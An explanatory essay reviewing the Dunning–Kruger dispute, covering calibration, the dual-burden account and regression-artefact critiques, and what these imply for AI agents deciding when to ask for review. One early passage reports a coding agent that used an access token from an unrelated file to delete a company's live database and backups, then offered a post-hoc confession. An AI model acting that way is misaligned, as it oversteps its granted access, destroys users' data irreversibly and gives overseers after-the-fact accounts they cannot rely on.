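# Do people know when they are out of their depth? The Dunning–Kruger dispute and what it implies for AI agents that decide when to ask for review

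## What it means to know the limits of one's competence, and how it is measured

People who do skilled work have to judge both what the right answer is and whether they are competent to give it without help. The second judgement is a form of metacognition, which means judgement about one's own thinking, such as how likely one's answer is to be right. The best-known finding about it is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, in which the people who score lowest on a test tend to overestimate their performance most. The name refers only to the pattern, whose cause psychologists have disputed for more than two decades.

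This matters in practice because many workplaces rely on self-escalation, in which an agent, human or AI, decides for itself whether to refer a matter to someone else before acting. For example, a junior doctor calls a senior one, or a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands as well as write text, stops and asks the user to confirm. The weakness is that the agent making the decisions also chooses which ones get checked. Reviewers see only the cases the agent had doubts about, so even better reviewers would not catch the errors it made without doubt.

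Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, once made a mistake of this kind. *What's the Trouble?* (Groopman, 2007) describes the patient, a very fit forest ranger in his early forties who had a sharp pain in his chest that hurt with each breath. Croskerry put the pain down to a strained muscle, told the ranger that his suspicion of a heart problem was "about zero" (quoted in Thomas, *Signals, noise, context*), and sent him home. The ranger had unstable angina, chest pain from diseased coronary arteries that often comes before a heart attack. Croskerry would have known what angina was, but he had so little suspicion of a heart problem that he had no reason to ask a colleague for a second look.

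The AI case is harder to interpret. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete some cloud storage, which turned out to be tied to the live database. The cloud provider, Railway, did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway says it has since restored the data. When the company's founder asked for an explanation, the agent produced the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying."

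That sentence is weak evidence about what happened before the deletion. Language models generate such accounts afterwards from the conversation, often in a tone that suits the user. So the confession doesn't show whether the model had a usable signal of uncertainty and went ahead anyway or had no such signal, and these two faults need different remedies.

### Noticing and acting

Psychologists make the same distinction for people. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework that has shaped most of the research, which divides metacognition into monitoring and control. *Monitoring* is assessing what one knows. A doctor facing a patient might ask whether the relevant facts come to mind, or whether they have treated anyone similar. *Control* is acting on that assessment by treating the patient, looking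 something up, or referring them to a specialist. Croskerry's monitoring failed, but his control worked, because he acted appropriately on a mistaken assessment. In the opposite case, monitoring works but control fails, as when a doctor feels unsure but keeps quiet because asking would take time or hurt their standing.

Monitoring can concern a whole ability or a single case. A *global self-assessment* is a person's overall estimate of their ability, score or rank, such as "I am in the top third of my class at logic". *Self-monitoring* is a person's sense, while facing a particular problem, of whether they can handle it. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, have argued that doctors rarely need the overall estimate and instead need to spot the specific cases in which they should slow down. Fraundorf and colleagues think both skills are useful and note that hardly anyone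 has compared them directly.

Eva and Regehr seem to be right about daily decisions. A doctor may know accurately that she is a good diagnostician and still not know whether she has misdiagnosed today's patient. Global judgements matter earlier, when people choose which jobs to take on. An orthopaedic surgeon who treats only adult hips and knees, for example, has decided in advance to refer many other patients elsewhere. The distinction matters here because most Dunning–Kruger studies measure global self-assessment, while most escalation depends on self-monitoring.

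### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfident" is a loose word, and for a long time researchers used it loosely. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three meanings:

- *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five questions right on a ten-item quiz, and got three, has overestimated his score.
- *Overplacement* is thinking one did better relative to others than one did. A student who guesses that hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. The better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to place themselves above the middle of their group, is the best-known example.
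- *Overprecision* is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate, whichever way the belief errs. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% sure to contain, say, the length of the Nile, the ranges people give contain the true figure less than half the time.

The three forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. People routinely rate themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle, for example. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants on average put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon at 6%. Overprecision is more persistent. Its size varies with how researchers ask the question, but the variations Moore and Healy reviewed did not produce underprecision.

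This makes it harder to infer from overconfidence that someone will refuse help. Deferring makes sense when the other person is more likely to be right, so the decision depends partly on how people compare themselves with others. Someone facing a hard problem may believe that they probably got it right, which favours going ahead, and also that most people would do better, which favours handing over. Which belief has more influence is an empirical question, and finding that people overestimate their scores on difficult tests does not answer it. Overprecision seems to threaten self-escalation more directly, because it narrows the range of outcomes a person takes seriously, and the possibility of being wrong is usually among the first to be excluded.

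On a single question, overestimating one's performance cannot be separated from being too certain. Someone who is 90% sure of answers that turn out right 70% of the time is doing both. Studies that collect confidence answer by answer therefore need another pair of measures.

### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of answers they get right at that confidence. *Resolution* is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

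Someone who answers ten questions, says she is 70% sure of each answer, and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because her confidence is the same for the right answers and the wrong ones. If she can send three of the ten answers to a reviewer who never errs, she has to pick them at random. On average, the reviewer catches 0.9 errors and about two wrong answers remain.

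A second person also gets seven right, but he says he is 95% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. He is poorly calibrated, because his confidence averages about 90% while only 70% of his answers are right, and the answers he calls 80% certain are always wrong. But if he sends the reviewer the three answers he is least sure of, the reviewer catches every mistake, so he is much safer than the first person at choosing what to refer.

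Calibration still matters. The second person did well because he had three slots to fill and only needed to rank his answers. Many real rules instead use a threshold, such as "ask if you are less than 75% sure", and under that rule he would ask about nothing. This is fairly easy to fix, because anyone with a record of his past answers can see that his 80% answers can't be trusted and move the threshold to 85%. No threshold helps the first person, who would refer all ten answers at 75% and none at 65%. Her confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an outsider can't correct that from a track record.

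Both measures have practical problems. Measuring calibration requires people to state their confidence as a number. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that medical assessments often collect phrases like "somewhat confident" instead, which nobody can show to be too high or too low. Resolution tends to look better when the task is easier for the person, a problem that researchers handle with a signal-detection measure called meta-d′. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee safety in an individual case. A doctor who is right in exactly 95% of the diagnoses she is 95% sure of will still misdiagnose one in twenty of those patients, and she will feel no more doubt about that patient than about the other nineteen.

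### How well people know their own abilities

There is far more evidence on global self-assessment than on self-monitoring because it is easy to collect. Researchers ask people how good they are, test them, and correlate the two. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses of such studies, in areas including school work, sport, medicine and jobs. The correlation between self-evaluation and performance averaged .29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it varied a good deal by domain.

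| Ability | Meta-analyses | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | .63 |
| Academic ability | 7 | .33 |
| Intellectual ability | 1 | .33 |
| Sports ability | 2 | .31 |
| Vocational skills | 6 | .26 |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 |
| Memory | 1 | .15 |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | .09 |

Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of the spread. People learning a language constantly find out whether others understand them, while people who think they can spot a liar almost never learn whether the other person was lying. Medicine is uncomfortably close to lie detection in this respect, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital, or die without the first doctor hearing of it.

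People also rated themselves more accurately when the question was narrower. Ratings of a specific skill correlated .28 with performance, compared with .18 for broad ratings, and people judged themselves more accurately on simple tasks (.32) than on highly complex ones (.20). Surprisingly, ratings made before the test (.27) were almost as accurate as those made after it (.29), although one would expect taking a test to teach people something about how good they are at it. Each comparison rests on a handful of meta-analyses and has no significance test, so the small gaps deserve little trust.

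Studies of intelligence find similar results. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 154 effect sizes from 41 studies and found a correlation of .33 between self-estimated and measured cognitive ability. An update, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), combined 278 effect sizes covering 36,833 people and found a correlation of .30, with a 95% confidence interval from .27 to .33. In the earlier analysis, people judged themselves more accurately when the question named a clear comparison group, but the update found no such advantage. In both, people estimated their numerical ability more accurately than their general intelligence.

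A correlation of about .3 between self-ratings and test scores suggests that people have some idea how good they are, but it is far too low for a self-rating to replace a test. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating will also have the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who rates themselves higher than 84% of people do has an expected score only around the 62nd percentile, and a nearly 40% chance of being below average. An employer who exempted the most confident staff from review would therefore do a little better than one who chose staff at random.

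Zell and Krizan state that a correlation cannot show the direction or size of a bias, so .29 is compatible with general overestimation, general underestimation, or a mixture. If every person in a study added twenty points to their estimate, the correlation would not change. Measurement error in the tests accounts for part of the gap between .29 and a perfect correlation. In the ten meta-analyses that gave both corrected and uncorrected correlations, correcting for this error raised the average from .27 to .35. A correlation also pools everybody, so it cannot show whether low scorers judge themselves less accurately than high scorers.

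It also does not measure self-monitoring. Fraundorf and colleagues report a meta-analysis of experiments in which people studied a list of items and rated how likely they were to remember each one later. Those ratings correlated .42 with later performance when people gave them straight after studying, and .75 after a delay. These correlations compare items within one person's list, so they can't be compared directly with .29. Still, they suggest that people may be better at judging which of their own answers are likely to be right than at ranking themselves among other people, which is encouraging for self-escalation.

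The Dunning–Kruger dispute bears on whether that encouragement extends to the least competent. In the original 1999 experiments, on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves most and the top performers slightly underestimated themselves. If low scorers only overestimate their scores, an outsider can correct for it, as with the overconfident man above. If they also cannot tell their good answers from their bad ones, the people who most need review will also be the worst at judging when to ask for it.

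Dunning and Kruger's explanation, the dual-burden account, is that people need the same skills to do a task well as to see that they have done it badly, so poor performers lack the means to notice their failures. Some critics argue that the pattern is a statistical artefact, which regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect (people's tendency to rate themselves above average) would together produce even if everyone had equal insight. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Others, including Moore and Healy, argue that people with only a rough idea of how they did reasonably guess closer to the score they expected beforehand, so low scorers guess too high and high scorers too low.

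## The view that the unskilled lack the means to see their own failings

The dual-burden account holds that checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. To judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a person needs the same knowledge of grammar that it takes to write a grammatical one, so someone who lacks that knowledge will write a bad sentence and then see nothing wrong with it. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that many intellectual and social skills work like this, and that this is a large part of why poor performers overrate themselves.

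On this view, both skilled and unskilled people choose the answer that looks most sensible to them. When they judge how they did, they use the same knowledge that produced the answer, so it still looks sensible. A poor performer therefore notices few of their many mistakes and concludes that they did fine. Kruger and Dunning accept that vanity may inflate the estimate further, but their explanation doesn't depend on it. By the same reasoning, watching better performers doesn't help, because a poor performer can't see that the others' answers are better.

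Good performers make a different mistake. They can tell which of their answers are right, but they assume that everyone else found the questions just as easy. They should therefore rank themselves too low among their peers while judging their own scores about right.

*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011), a long review of the research, cites a study of first-year nursing students that illustrates the idea. Each student dressed a wound and then watched a video of the procedure with an instructor. The students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the mistakes with gloves that their instructors saw, but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions. They could see an error only if they knew the rule it broke, and they presumably knew the rules about gloves but not those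 about swabs.

### The four experiments

All the participants in the 1999 paper were Cornell undergraduates. They took a test and then estimated their percentile rank, where 50 is average. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored the students on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Eight comedians supplied ratings, but the researchers dropped one who disagreed with all the others, which shows how subjective the standard was.

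The other studies used questions with definite answers. In Study 2, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test. In Study 3, 84 students answered 20 questions on English grammar. In Study 4, 140 students tried ten versions of the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle. It shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, with a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other", and asks which cards one must turn over to test the rule. (The answer is A and 4.)

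| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic (law school questions) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The humour estimates are for ability, and the rest are for performance on the test. The top quarter also ranked themselves too low for humour, though Kruger and Dunning plotted those results without giving the numbers.

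The bottom quarter overestimated their scores as well as their ranks. On the law school questions, they thought they had got an average of 14.2 out of 20 right but actually got 9.6. In grammar, they thought they had got 12.9 right but actually got 9.2. The gap was widest on the card puzzles, where they thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 but had actually solved 0.3.

The top quarter fit the account less well. They estimated their grammar score at 16.9, close to the true 16.4, as one would expect of people who know their own work and misjudge everyone else's. But on the law school questions they guessed 14.0 and scored 16.9, so there they seem to have underrated their own work too.

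Kruger and Dunning anticipated the main objection, writing that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom. Krueger and Mueller built a full critique on that point three years later. Kruger and Dunning replied, among other things, that the bottom quarter misjudged themselves nearly four times as badly as the top quarter, whereas regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends. This reply is weak because a general habit of rating oneself above average would enlarge the errors at the bottom and shrink those at the top. The imbalance also depends on the measure. According to an article in Scientific American, both groups guessed they had scored about 14 out of 20 on the law school questions, so the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by roughly 20 percentage points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by roughly 15.

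### Seeing other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning had better replies in the later parts of Studies 3 and 4, where they tested predictions that do not follow from regression to the mean.

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student marked five classmates' tests, chosen to match the range of scores in the whole group, then looked at their own test again and re-rated themselves. If poor performers can't recognise good answers, they should also mark other people's tests badly. As predicted, the bottom quarter's marks correlated less with the true scores (.37) than the top quarter's did (.66).

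After seeing what other people wrote, the top quarter raised their estimate of their own test performance from about the 70th percentile to about the 80th, closer to their actual rank at the 89th. The bottom quarter read several papers better than their own, but their estimate went from about the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The marking result is the stronger of the two. Bad luck on a test could make someone look overconfident, but it would not make them worse at marking a stranger's test weeks later. The re-rating result is less secure because the groups were small and both raised their estimates of how they had done on the test. Kruger and Dunning also tested each group's change separately, and finding a significant change in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups responded differently.

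If the finding holds, poor performers may not learn when to ask for help by working alongside better ones, because they may think a better answer is a mistake.

### Teaching people the rule

Study 4 was a randomized experiment. All 140 students did the card puzzles and rated themselves. Kruger and Dunning then gave half of them ten minutes of written training in solving such puzzles, while the other half spent the time on an unrelated task. Then everyone went back through their own test, marked which answers they thought were right, and rated themselves again.

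After the training, students in the bottom quarter lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, and their estimated rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. Those who went over their work again without the training left their estimated rank at the 55th percentile and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3, which made it slightly less accurate.

Because people were randomly assigned to the training, this result is more than a correlation. The test was over before the training began, so nobody's score could change. If low scorers overestimated themselves only because their scores happened to be low, the training should not have changed their estimates. It changed them a lot, so knowing how to do the task causes people to judge their past work more accurately. Kruger and Dunning note the paradox that the way to show people their incompetence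 is to make them competent. This is little help to someone who has to decide today whether to ask for a second opinion.

It is less clear that the experiment supports Kruger and Dunning's claim about metacognitive skill. They measured that skill by counting how many of the ten puzzles each student correctly marked as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students averaged 9.3 and the untrained ones 3.5. But these students had got almost everything wrong, so nearly every answer they marked as right lowered their score. A student who solved no puzzles and claims to have solved six must score four. The untrained students' 3.5 is therefore close to ten minus their overestimate, and for this group the statistical finding that poor metacognitive skill accounts for the overestimation is nearly circular. The measure also can't show whether these students could separate their right answers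 from their wrong ones, since they had hardly any right answers.

The training effect also has a modest reading. Learning the rule is rather like receiving the answer key, and nobody doubts that people with the key can mark their own papers. The dispute is about people who have not learned the rule. Their ignorance may convince them that they did well, or it may only leave them with little evidence, so that they guess something near what they usually expect of themselves. Either possibility would produce high estimates before the training and lower ones after it.

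### Where the account should not apply

The account covers only tasks in which doing and judging draw on the same knowledge. Kruger and Dunning give golf as an exception. A player who knows all about course management and club selection may still hit the ball onto the bonnet of a Ford Taurus, and can see that a partner's ball has gone 250 yards down the fairway. In the Nautilus interview *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning says he knows he is a horrible golfer because his ball goes off into the trees. Golfers need good coordination to hit the ball well but only eyesight to see where it went. A programmer whose code won't run can also see the failure, but one whose code runs and gives subtly wrong results is more like the student of grammar, who needs the same knowledge to write correctly and to spot mistakes.

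Dunning's 2011 review offers some evidence for this boundary. In an older analysis by Mabe and West, self-ratings correlated .47 with performance in athletic tasks, but only .17 in medical tasks and .04 in managerial skill. Zell and Krizan's more recent figures give the boundary less support, because people judged their sporting ability no more accurately than their academic ability, and their language competence most accurately of all. The language result is unexpected because grammar is the standard example of a skill in which doing and judging overlap, though the constant feedback that language learners get may make up for the overlap. Neither set of correlations measures overestimation, so neither tests the boundary directly.

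*The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) describes another finding that is hard to reconcile with this view. The usual pattern appeared when people pointed at dots that flashed up on a touchscreen, a task that requires hardly any knowledge. Dunning could reply that people can't easily see their misses when the dot only flashes up. Still, if the pattern appears where the dual burden should be absent, something else must be able to produce it.

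The account has another limit, which matters more for asking for help. People must know enough to come up with an answer before they can be wrongly confident in it. Kruger and Dunning observe that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. Dunning contrasts them with the amateur who rewires the house after watching a neighbour do it once. Complete beginners are therefore fairly safe, because they don't know enough to try. The risk lies more with people who know enough to try but too little to notice their mistakes.

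### Results from medical schools and exams

Dunning often cites *Assessing proficiency in adult basic life support* (Vnuk, Owen and Plummer, 2006), in which 95 first-year medical students learning resuscitation at Flinders University in Australia performed a short emergency exercise on a manikin. The students graded themselves on a six-point scale, watched a video of their performance, and graded themselves again. An expert also graded the recordings. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) reports that 36 students failed, and that three of them recognised this before seeing the video and 17 did afterwards.

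This is alarming if one is relying on students to say when they aren't ready, because at least 33 of them would have gone on to a real patient without saying anything. But it is weaker evidence for the dual burden. According to Dunning's 2011 review, only three students in the whole class thought they had failed. The students who had passed were right about their result, but they may have had no more insight than the ones who were wrong. Across the class, Vnuk and colleagues found almost no agreement between the students' grades and the expert's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.03 before the video and 0.002 after it. If 14 more students had correctly recognised their failure, agreement should have gone up. It didn't, so some of the 17 had probably passed.

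Dunning's other medical example is a much larger study, *Medical student self-assessment of performance on an obstetrics and gynecology clerkship* (Edwards, Kellner and colleagues, 2003), in which 1,152 students over ten years were asked to predict their grades. Dunning reports that those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. (In his 2011 review, he says the weaker students expected a B+, which would make their error larger.) Edwards and colleagues found that the odds of overestimating were 4.38 times as high in the bottom third of the class as in the top third.

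Some of that gap is unavoidable, because students with lower grades have more room to overestimate and those with an A have none. Course length was associated with overestimation nearly as strongly as class rank was. The odds of overestimating were 3.61 times as high among students who spent six weeks on the clerkship as among those who spent eight. This fits the dual-burden account if the extra two weeks also taught students what they didn't know, but those weeks could equally have given them time to find out how the department graded.

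Dunning's 2011 review cites an experiment by the economist Paul Ferraro as evidence that people don't inflate these estimates merely to save face. Ferraro sold students insurance on their final exam in exchange for exam points. A 10-point policy returned 20 points if they finished in the bottom half of the class, and a 4-point policy returned 8 if they finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Twice as many students chose the 4-point policy, although the 10-point policy covered twice as many people and returned more. More than 80% of those who bought the 4-point policy finished in the bottom half and got nothing back.

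Telling people how they scored doesn't always help either. In a study of emotional intelligence that Dunning reports from his own group, business students saw how their scores compared with national norms and could then buy a book on the subject at half price. Among the top quarter of scorers, 64% wanted the book, compared with 19% of the bottom quarter. The weakest students had the information that, according to the dual-burden account, they normally lack, and most still turned down the book. In the terms of the previous section, this looks like a failure of control more than of monitoring, though some students may have doubted the test.

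### What low scorers did not claim

In the popular version of this view, stupid people rate their own intelligence higher than clever people rate theirs. The graph that usually accompanies this claim online, which McIntosh and Della Sala describe, is an artistic invention based on no data. It shows confidence rising sharply to a peak called "Mt. Stupid" among people who know almost nothing.

In the real data, low scorers ranked themselves below high scorers. The difference was small on the law school questions (62nd percentile against 68th) and larger on the card puzzles (53rd against 79th). The one exception was in guessed scores on the law school questions, where the bottom quarter's guess was slightly higher than the top quarter's, 14.2 against 14.0. Low scorers seem to have had some idea that they were weaker than others but very little idea how much weaker.

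The claim is about lacking a particular skill, not about stupidity. Kruger and Dunning wrote in a footnote that "incompetent" meant less competent than one's peers at a given skill, and that they were not claiming such people would be incompetent at anything else. The bottom quarter in their studies were students at a highly selective university. Dunning told Nautilus that everyone has pockets of incompetence and that his biggest regret is that the name has become an insult. This version of the claim is more useful for self-escalation because it shows that an organisation can't solve the problem by hiring clever people, since a brilliant surgeon may be in the bottom quarter at reading statistics.

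### Two meanings of "effect"

Some of the argument over whether the Dunning–Kruger effect is "real" comes from the word "effect", which Dunning uses for both a pattern of misjudgement and its explanation. His 2022 article begins with the explanation, describing the effect as the idea that people without expertise also lack what they would need to recognise that they lack it. By the end of the article, the effect is the pattern, which remains whatever causes it, so that "the quarrel is merely over what produces it". In 2026 he told Nautilus that many people take the effect to be just that poor performers don't know they are performing poorly, "but it's also the mechanism that connects those two failures". Other writers also use the word for the explanation. Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning-Kruger Fame* (2024), for instance, paraphrases the effect as the explanation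 alone.

Critics object because this lets evidence of the pattern be mistaken for evidence of its cause. Hardly anyone disputes that low scorers overestimate themselves, and researchers have found this among debaters, chess players and laboratory technicians. But finding the pattern in another group does not support the dual-burden account if regression to the mean and people's general tendency to overrate themselves would produce the same result. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) therefore use "Dunning–Kruger effect" only for the pattern and test the dual-burden account separately.

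Dunning fairly complains that his critics write as though the research had stopped at Study 2. The marking exercise and the training experiment do more than repeat the pattern, and anyone who explains it by regression alone has to account for both. He is also right that a medical student who expects a B− and gets a D is worrying whatever the reason, but the reason does affect the remedy. Accurate information about how similar students usually do should lower an optimistic guess, but it would not teach anyone to recognise a mistake.

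## The view that the pattern is a statistical artefact

Suppose that everyone, good or bad at a task, ranks themselves by the same rule. They start at the 65th percentile, because most people think they are somewhat better than average. They then move up or down by a quarter of a point for each point that their true rank lies above or below the middle:

estimate = 65 + 0.25 × (true percentile − 50)

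Individuals may land on either side of this figure, so the rule gives the average estimate of people at each rank.

| Quarter | Average true percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 55.6 | +43.1 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61.9 | +24.4 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.1 | +5.6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 74.4 | −13.1 |

This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, although the same rule applies to everyone in the example. The example's numbers are realistic. Kruger and Dunning gave figures for both the bottom and top quarters on three tests. On each test, a straight line between the two groups' average self-estimates gives an estimated percentile of 65 or 66 for someone at the 50th percentile. The line's slope is 0.08 for the law school questions, 0.11 for grammar and 0.34 for the card puzzles.

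Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, used this argument against the dual-burden account. (Joachim Krueger is not Justin Kruger, whose work he was criticising.) They explained the pattern using only regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect. If the people in the example start from 50 instead of 65, the bottom quarter rank themselves 28 points too high and the top quarter 28 points too low. If they start from 65 but their estimates rise point for point with their true rank, everyone is 15 points too high, except people near the top, whose estimates are limited by the end of the scale. Large errors at the bottom and small ones at the top appear only when both effects are present.

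Krueger and Mueller found the same thing when they repeated the study with real people. The errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either factor. They also tested several variables that might explain why low scorers overestimate themselves, and none did. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to ignore their own estimates of how others had done when predicting their rank. This is hard to reconcile with Kruger and Dunning's idea that good performers rank themselves too low because they think too well of everyone else.

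None of this refutes the dual-burden account. If poor performers can't see their mistakes, they will guess too high, which will flatten the line. Both accounts therefore predict a flat line, and Krueger and Mueller mainly argue that the graph gives no reason to prefer the dual-burden account, which is the more elaborate of the two.

The slope can also be misleading about how much people know about their own rank. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out that it depends both on how well estimates correlate with true ranks and on how widely the estimates vary compared with the ranks. A slope of 0.25 could come from poorly informed people, whose estimates vary as widely as their ranks but correlate with them at only .25, or from well-informed but timid people, whose estimates follow their ranks perfectly but all fall between 52.5 and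 77.5. A manager could put the timid people in exact order of skill from their estimates, but the poorly informed people's estimates would be of little use. Averages by quarter look the same in both cases. The mean correlation of .29 in Zell and Krizan's review suggests that real people are mostly poorly informed.

### Bad luck and poor self-knowledge

Critics who attribute the pattern to regression often mean one of two things. One is luck in the test score. Two students might both know enough to get 12 out of 20 and expect to get 12. If one guesses well and gets 14 while the other guesses badly and gets 10, the unlucky student looks weaker and overconfident, even though the two are equally skilled and judged their skill correctly.

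Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, put this into algebra:

- score = skill + luck
- expected score = skill + overconfidence
- overestimation = expected score − score = overconfidence − luck

Good luck raises the score and lowers the measured overestimation by the same amount. The two measures will therefore move in opposite directions even if skill and overconfidence have nothing to do with each other. When researchers plot overestimation against score, luck changes the slope by

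−(1 + b) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores),

where b is the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill. If b is zero and luck accounts for half the variance in scores, each extra point on the test will appear to reduce overestimation by half a point, though skill has no effect on overconfidence at all.

The derivation assumes that people make their predictions before the test. Kruger and Dunning asked students afterwards, when they may have known something about their luck, such as how many answers they had guessed. Feld and colleagues show that this knowledge can shrink the distortion but does not remove it if people are still unaware of some of their luck.

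The distortion can be large. Krueger and Mueller gave people two difficult tests and two easy ones. Scores on the difficult tests correlated only .17, compared with .56 for the easy ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter on one difficult test, who rank around the 12th percentile, would average about the 44th percentile on the other. Someone in that group who put herself at the 44th percentile would look more than 30 points overconfident, even though her estimate of her ability was about right. On the easy tests, the bottom quarter on one would average about the 30th percentile on the other.

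McIntosh and Della Sala call the fault "double dipping", because researchers use one score both to sort people by ability and to decide whether they have overestimated themselves. The obvious remedy is to sort people by a different test. Researchers have since tried this and other corrections, including instrumental variables. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed tests for a pattern beyond what regression to the mean would produce.

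The other source of regression is a weak link between people's skill and their beliefs about it, which a better test would not remove. Francis Galton, who first described regression to the mean in the 1880s, noticed that very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. Measuring everyone's height more precisely would not have changed that, because parents' height is only a partial guide to their children's. Similarly, if people had only a vague idea of their own skill, low scorers on a perfect test would still overestimate themselves and high scorers would still underestimate themselves.

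*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, traces much of the confusion to these two arguments. Krueger and Mueller made both without separating them clearly. Kruger and Dunning answered only the one about luck, by showing that correcting for unreliable tests left much of the pattern in place, and Dunning later cited such corrections as if they answered both. The post also notes that luck matters less when the question is how someone did on a particular test, because a student who got 60% of the answers right still scored 60%, even if some were lucky guesses. Luck becomes a problem when researchers treat that score as a measure of skill.

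In his 2011 review, Dunning objected that calling the pattern regression only relabels it, since someone still has to explain why people's beliefs about their performance correlate so weakly with it. Replication Index replies that uncertainty is enough to explain this, and that the regression account doesn't require good and poor performers to differ in how well they can judge themselves.

Dunning is right that a weak link between people's skill and their beliefs about it is a fact about people, so only the part of the pattern that comes from luck is purely an artefact of measurement. But on the dual-burden account, the least skilled also have a special difficulty in judging themselves, which a graph of averages can't establish. People might also have good reason to stay close to a prior expectation when they have little evidence, as Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) argue in *A rational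 model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*.

The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021) that even if regression explains the whole pattern, people who do badly still expected to do better. But if luck produces much of the pattern, one bad score doesn't prove that someone is both incompetent and deluded.

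### Why difficulty changes who looks unaware

If optimism makes the errors larger at the bottom, pessimism should make them larger at the top. Burson, Larrick and Klayman built a test of the dual-burden account on this prediction in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006). In their "noise-plus-bias" model, people at all levels of skill judge their rank with similar amounts of random error. They also share a bias that depends on how hard the task seems. Changing only the starting point in the earlier rule shows what should happen:

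| Task | Starting point | Bottom quarter: estimate | Bottom quarter: error | Top quarter: estimate | Top quarter: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems easy | 65 | 56 | +43 | 74 | −13 |
| Seems moderate | 50 | 41 | +28 | 59 | −28 |
| Seems hard | 35 | 26 | +13 | 44 | −43 |

In three studies covering 12 tasks, Burson and colleagues found that the best and worst performers misjudged their rank by similar amounts on moderately difficult tasks. On harder tasks, the Dunning–Kruger pattern reversed, and the best performers were further off than the worst.

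This change in bias, which Moore and Healy describe, has good support. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the 1999 study in which Justin Kruger first showed it. Their preregistered replication, with 756 American online workers, got the same result. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve vanity. People usually know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Someone who has just struggled through a hard test knows that it went badly but has little evidence about the others, and so can reasonably suppose that the others did better. After an easy test, the same reasoning leads people to think that they beat most of the others.

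These findings weaken one of the more persuasive features of the original graph, that skilled people seem to know where they stand. When a task seems easy, nearly everyone ranks themselves fairly high, so the top quarter can be accurate without any special insight. The bottom quarter can look perceptive for the same reason on a task that seems hard, because nearly everyone ranks themselves low.

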